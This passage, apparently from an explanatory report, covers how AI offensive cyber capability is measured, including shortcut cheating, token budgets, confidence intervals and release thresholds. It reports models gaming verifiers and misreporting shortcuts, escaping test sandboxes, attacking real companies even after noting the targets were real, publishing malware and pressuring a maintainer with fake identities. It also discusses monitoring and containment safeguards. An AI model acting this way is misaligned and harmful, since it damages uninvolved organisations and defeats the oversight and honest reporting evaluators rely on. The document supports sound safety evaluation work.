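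AISI staff read transcripts before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has affected those results. The rates therefore don't mean that a tenth of AISI's published successes are false. A benchmark that checks only the flag lacks the safeguard of transcript review. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models.

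Asking a model whether it took a shortcut is not a reliable alternative. When AISI asked models about their attempted shortcuts, the models didn't always acknowledge them and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Faulty tasks can add to the safety risk. AISI set up one task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The agent kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. The attempt set off a security alert and caused no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

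### Why realism makes tests more dangerous

A real attacker can download tools, read a product's documentation, search for published attacks and send stolen data to a server elsewhere. An agent without internet access can do none of this unless the testers provide substitutes. With access, it can also reach people and companies that never agreed to take part.

Other features of realistic tests add to the risk. Testers often turn off the filters that block misuse (see Section 5). They also give simulated companies convincing names, websites and documents. The better the imitation, the harder it is for an agent to notice that it has left the test and is attacking a real company.

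Siddik (2026) argues in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* that the test environment is part of the security boundary. A benchmark score measures the agent's performance under fixed conditions, not how well the testers contained it.

### Attacks on real organisations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test through a zero-day flaw. The models then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. This led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

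All six were CTF tasks in test environments from the security company Irregular. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left that access open.

- In four runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
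- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public collection. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.
- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, partly through SQL injection.

Opus 4.7 kept attacking even after it wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three separate incidents. But AISI reported later, in September, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on shared software in simulations more often than earlier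 OpenAI models.

OpenAI described a similar case in which a model attacked a real website because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. That test also had internet access by mistake.

AISI's own incident had a different cause, because AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

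In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior, since agents also went outside the task's scope in runs with correct instructions.

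Such incidents also spoil the measurement. An agent that attacks a real company is no longer attempting the task, so its result is a poor measure of the intended skill. In AISI's test, one agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The later runs were therefore not independent attempts, although an ordinary success rate would count them as such.

### The pause and the new safeguards

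Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. Gizmodo later quoted the company as saying it had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models. Irregular also paused the affected tests, and AISI paused those with the highest risk.

On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume after three changes. First, staff now have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Second, AISI now monitors tests as they run. In July, it had noticed the problem only because its general security system detected unusual data leaving the network. Third, AISI reviewed how it designs tests and added more checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

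US agencies published voluntary guidance later that month. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance recommends stronger technical barriers, independent auditors and rules for when to shut a test down. It also warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president had told Congress that companies do nearly that, because tests produce too much data for people to read. A practical compromise is to have software search every run and people read the suspicious ones, along with a random sample of the rest.

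Technical barriers matter more than instructions. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented its incidents, but agents in AISI's cheating study broke explicit rules. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) advises testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, login details that expire quickly, and emergency shutdown drills.

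### What offline testing costs

Testing SQL injection offline leaves out little, because the application and its database can run in containers and testers can install the usual attack tools in advance. CVE-Bench also includes its own stand-in for an outside server. Offline tests leave out more when attacks depend on other people or services, as with phishing, attacks through shared software, and attacks on cloud accounts. A low offline score on these attacks may only mean that the test lacked something the attack needed.

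Testers can restore some realism with local copies of documentation, software packages and public websites. A connection that allows only approved downloads is more flexible but adds something else to attack. According to Siddik, OpenAI's models had only a restricted connection for software packages and escaped through a flaw in it.

An isolated network may also make it easier for an agent to recognise a test and behave differently. AISI found in April that an agent in one of its closed environments could identify the institute by name, despite attempts to prevent this.

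To estimate how much blocking internet access lowers scores on a particular benchmark, researchers could run the same tasks offline with and without a local library of documents and tools. If the library raises the score from 30% to 45%, the test without it underestimates an attacker who has those resources. If the score hardly changes, internet access would probably add risk without making the result much more accurate.

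### What to check before trusting a score

A reader can learn a lot from how the testers describe their methods. These are the most useful things to look for:

- The report should name the benchmark's version and say exactly what effect the verifier checks. It should also say whether the testers tried to fool it, for example with a failed login or a command that never runs.
- Someone should have solved every task in the intended way, using the same set-up as the agent. Otherwise, a failure may reflect a broken task.
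- Secrets should change between runs, and each run should start from a clean copy that earlier agents can't have altered.
- The testers should say how they treated shortcuts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, but 10 of the successes are shortcuts. Its score is 50% if the shortcuts count, 40% if they count as failures, and 44% if the testers remove those runs.
- People should have read a random sample of the successful runs. If a tenth of the successes were shortcuts, a sample of 30 would miss them all only about 4% of the time, while a sample of five would do so 59% of the time.
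- The report should state whether the agent had internet access and whether its misuse filters were on. Siddik also recommends that testers list every tool, login and outgoing connection, test those connections before the run, keep network records, and decide in advance who can stop the test.

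## How are results turned into a measure of offensive capability?

A score measures offensive capability only for a particular agent, budget and set of targets. Changing the budget alone can change the result a lot. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that leading models given 2.5 million tokens can reliably complete tasks that take an expert about 2 hours, and that raising the budget to 50 million tokens extends this to tasks of about 14 hours. Evaluators therefore have to state a claim, choose baselines, fix the budget and scaffold, repeat the test and report the uncertainty before interpreting the score.

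### The claim and its baselines

A testable claim about offensive capability would be that GPT-5.5, using the Codex scaffold and given only each site's address, exploits at least 15% of the listed flaws in 15 named applications within a limit of 150 steps and two hours. The broader claim that GPT-5.5 can hack websites is too vague to test.

The claim also determines how much evidence is needed. One verified success can show that a model can do a task, but to show that it can't, evaluators need many attempts with a generous budget, because any restriction in the test could have caused the failure.

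Baselines show how much of a score comes from the agent's skill. Earlier sections contain an example of each kind.

| Baseline | What the comparison tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Whether the agent has learned which actions to choose | Random SQIRL found 32 of the 33 real flaws that trained SQIRL found |
| Fixed script | Whether the task requires learning at all | A short script matched the agents in the simulated SQL environment |
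| Existing scanner | Whether the agent improves on current tools | The best scanner found 25 of SQIRL's 33 flaws |
| Professionals | How hard the task is for people | ARTEMIS ranked above nine of Lin and colleagues' ten professionals |

METR (2026) points out that evaluators need a common unit, such as dollars, to compare the costs of agents and people. Irregular has proposed cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an agent costs $85 per run and completes an attack in 3 of 10 runs, each success costs about $283. An expert who needs 20 hours at $60 an hour costs $1,200, although a fair comparison would also include the cost of experts who fail.

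### Budget and scaffold

Folkerts, Payne and colleagues found in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* that performance on cyber ranges rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau and no special skill required of the operator. For Claude Opus 4.6, the average on The Last Ones rose from 9.8 of 32 steps to about 16. This gives a rough formula for the number of steps *S* with a budget of *T* million tokens:

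$$S(T) \approx 9.8 + 6\,\log_{10}(T/10)$$

Each doubling of the token budget adds about 1.8 steps. If the trend continued, the model would need about 50 billion tokens to complete all 32 steps on average. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for this model, so a 50-billion-token run would cost more than $42,000. Newer models finished the range with 100 million tokens or fewer, so waiting for a better model was far cheaper than buying more tokens for an old one.

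Shorter tasks follow the same pattern. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so the main expense is repeating many tasks.

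AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success was lowest at an intermediate budget. An agent with a very small budget rarely succeeds, so each success is expensive, while much of a very large budget is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. The intermediate budget is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but an evaluator who wants to know the limit of a model's ability should also test larger budgets.

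McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend reporting results over a range of budgets instead of a single one. All ten models they examined on AISI's separate cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, probably because it couldn't get much further, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, probably because it had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve may also result from a time limit or a poor scaffold, so it needs interpretation too.

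The rules for submitting answers can also affect the score. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the software reported whether an agent had succeeded and let it try again if it hadn't. This is realistic for an attacker who can see stolen data on the screen, but less so for an agent that has to decide whether a suspicious reply indicates a real flaw.

Evaluators would ideally use the same scaffold for every model when comparing models, and the scaffold that suits each model when measuring its best performance. Liu and colleagues mostly did the latter, pairing GPT-5.5 with Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code. They also ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 in Claude Code because those models have no scaffold of their own. The ranking therefore compares combinations of model and scaffold.

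### Repeated attempts

GPT-5.5 exploited an average of 16.1% of the flaws on WebExploitBench per attempt, and 28.2% in at least one of three attempts. If every flaw were equally likely to be found and the attempts were independent, the second figure would be

$$1-(1-0.161)^3 \approx 41\%$$

That would be 45 of the 110 flaws, but GPT-5.5 found only 31. The table compares the expected numbers with the observed ones from Section 4.

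| Attempts that found the flaw | Expected number of flaws | Observed number of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 79 |
| One | 37 | 14 |
| Two | 7 | 12 |
| Three | 0.5 | 5 |

The successes cluster on the same flaws because some flaws are much easier than others. Further attempts would therefore help less than the formula predicts. The formula gives 83% for ten attempts, but some of the 79 flaws that GPT-5.5 missed may be almost impossible for it to find.

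The average per attempt estimates what one run will achieve. The share found at least once is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the share found every time (5 of 110, or 4.5%) is more relevant to a defender who plans to run the agent only once. Developers don't all report the same measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that OpenAI uses single attempts for CVE-Bench but counts a task on its own cyber ranges as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Under that rule, an agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt would be credited with solving a task 81% of the time.

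A single attempt can also rank models in the wrong order. In the single-attempt results of Liu and colleagues, GLM-5.1 found 11.8% of the flaws and Qwen-3.7-Max 10.9%. Over three attempts, GLM-5.1 averaged 8.2% and Qwen-3.7-Max 12.4%.

### Confidence intervals

A success rate from a few runs is only an estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval works better for small samples than the simplest formula. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, it is

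$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z=1.96$$

| Successful runs | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76–100% |

The two middle rows show the results of the earlier and newer versions of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Their intervals overlap widely, though this doesn't prove that the two versions have the same success rate. If they did, a gap of at least three successes would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%, evaluators would need about 40 runs of each version. At $85 per run, the 80 runs would cost $6,800.

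The first row matters for safety decisions because an agent that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of more than a quarter.

These intervals assume independent runs. For GPT-5.5's web results, treating all 330 combinations of flaw and attempt as independent gives an interval of about 12% to 20%, while treating each flaw as one unit gives about 11% to 21%. The uncertainty about other web applications is larger still, because the flaws come from only 15 applications.

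Evaluators can save money by repeating only the tasks whose results are still uncertain. In a test of 200 items with ten attempts planned for each, the method in *Knowing When to Stop* removed 57% to 97% of the planned attempts. It is slower to stop for weak models, whose rare successes are easy to miss.

### Partial credit

Counting steps distinguishes between weak agents (see Section 5), but it can rank the less capable agent higher. Suppose agent A completes all 32 steps in three of ten runs and stops after step 10 in the others, while agent B always stops after step 17. B has the higher average (17 steps versus 16.6), but only A ever takes over the network. Evaluators should report both the average number of steps and the share of complete runs.

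The number of steps is also unsuitable as a sample size. Ten runs of a 32-step range don't provide 320 independent observations, because an agent that fails at step 11 never attempts the remaining 21 steps.

The step an agent reaches is weak evidence of why it stopped. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from this progress alone whether the model lacked a particular security skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

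### Refusals and crashed runs

Some runs end because the model refuses or the equipment fails. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent succeeds 18 times, fails 42 times and refuses 30 times, and that the other 10 runs crash. Its success rate depends on which runs count:

- 30% (18 of 60) if evaluators count only completed runs, which estimates ability without refusals;
- 20% (18 of 90) if refusals count as failures, which estimates what a user of the released model would achieve;
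- 18% (18 of 100) if crashes count as failures too, which mixes the agent's performance with the quality of the equipment.

Evaluators should publish all four counts. The 30% rate may be too high if the model tends to refuse the hardest tasks, because the remaining tasks would be easier than average. The rate would be 18% if every missing run had failed and 58% if every one had succeeded.

Liu and colleagues record why each run ended and leave refusals and technical failures out of their rates. AISI repeated the tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused and got past the refusals within a few more attempts. Repeating refused tasks is reasonable when estimating ability, since an attacker can also ask again. If the agent caused a crash, for example by overloading the target, the run should count as a failure, but evaluators can repeat a run that ended because of a power cut.

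Finding these cases may require reading the transcripts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 transcripts revealed both refusals and faulty tools.

### Time horizons

A time horizon measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete at a set success rate, where length is the time a human needs to do the task. For example, the AI Security Institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The agent may take more or less time than the expert.

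To estimate a horizon, researchers fit a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A common form is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time, *h*<sub>50</sub> is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h*<sub>50</sub> is 3 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 45 minutes, so horizons at different reliabilities are not comparable.

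Several groups have estimated how quickly these horizons double. The Lyptus Research figures come from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
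| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The institute's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did much better than the trend predicted.

The estimate depends on the token limit. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore mainly cuts off long tasks. For models released over the past year, raising the limit to 50 million makes the trend about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4 months to 2.5.

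Horizons become impossible to estimate when agents solve nearly everything, because without enough failures the curve can't show where success drops to 80%. The institute's longest task takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the lower token limit. This result would fit a horizon of either 15 hours or 15 weeks. The institute keeps the lower limit partly because it produces enough failures for an estimate, but the estimate then understates what the models can do with more tokens.

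Saturated tests can also hide differences between models. In early comparisons, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview appeared about equally capable, partly because scores on many benchmarks were close to the maximum and partly because some testers used an early version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, and estimated that the version of Mythos Preview released in April was 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

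### System cards and release decisions

Developers publish test results in the system cards for new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports five cyber evaluations and range tests by AISI. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5. It had improved at finding flaws but was far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic let all users search source code for flaws, which helps defenders, but continued to block such searches in compiled programs, a method attackers use more often.

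This decision depends on comparisons between models. If a low budget reduces every model's score by a similar amount, the ranking may still be correct. A decision based on a fixed threshold is more sensitive to the budget, because the same reduction could put a dangerous model's score below the threshold.

OpenAI uses such thresholds. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) says the company "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had reached the highest level, Critical. OpenAI based this conclusion on internal evaluations and expert judgement. This is a cautious standard, since OpenAI didn't wait for proof that the model was dangerous.

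OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then announced that a group of testers would get the advanced cyber abilities first. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it confirmed the Critical rating. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model among the new protections. OpenAI thus responded to the rating by tightening controls rather than withholding the model.

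### Capability and risk

Capability is what an agent can do under test conditions. Risk depends on capability, but also on who can use the agent, what it costs, who defends the target and what the attacker wants.

Two products with the same underlying ability can pose different risks. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable retains the abilities of Mythos, but that its safeguards block cyber requests or send them to a weaker model. Before that release, only about 200 organisations had access to Mythos. Open-weight models are harder to control because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies. AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability.

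Cost matters because attackers can repeat cheap attempts. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token range run costs $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a $1.19 run succeeded only 2% of the time, each success would cost about $60 on average, which is less than one Opus 4.6 run. But the attacker would need about 50 attempts per success, which would give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

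The attacker's aim determines how dangerous a low success rate is. A criminal who attacks 10,000 small websites with a 1% success rate breaks into about 100. A spy with the same success rate who needs one particular company's data will probably fail. Incomplete repairs can also make attacks easier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by building on an earlier model's progress on the same system.

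### Do benchmarks overstate or understate capability?

Benchmarks can overstate capability because most ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Some recorded successes may also be invalid (see Section 7). Tests of separate skills miss failures that occur when an agent has to combine those skills, so they should overestimate how often an agent completes an attack. Mythos Preview solved all of the AI Security Institute's longest separate tasks, but according to Epoch AI it completed only 29.2% of the end-to-end scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. *CyScenarioBench* argues, however, that tests of single tasks underestimate operational risk.

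Evidence from real software can also be misleading. In May 2026, after some companies had begun using Mythos Preview, 21 major organisations published 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws, but is less sure that it was better at finding them, because spending on the search rose sharply at the same time. In curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

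Benchmarks can understate an agent's capability if its budget is small, its scaffold is simple or the model refuses tasks. Impossible tasks also lower scores. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws allow the required attack. If the true figure is 65%, a score of 40% means the agent solved about 62% of the solvable tasks. Verifiers can also reject valid attacks that the designers didn't expect.

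There is stronger evidence for how token budgets affect scores than for how defenders do. Researchers have repeatedly raised the token limit while keeping the tasks and models the same, and scores on cyber tasks rose. The few experiments with defenders gave the defenders large advantages, such as a head start (see Section 5), so nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a typical security team would lower an agent's score. A low score with a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, since a larger budget could raise it. A high score on an undefended range is strong evidence of technical skill, but not that the model would succeed against a company that is watching for attacks.
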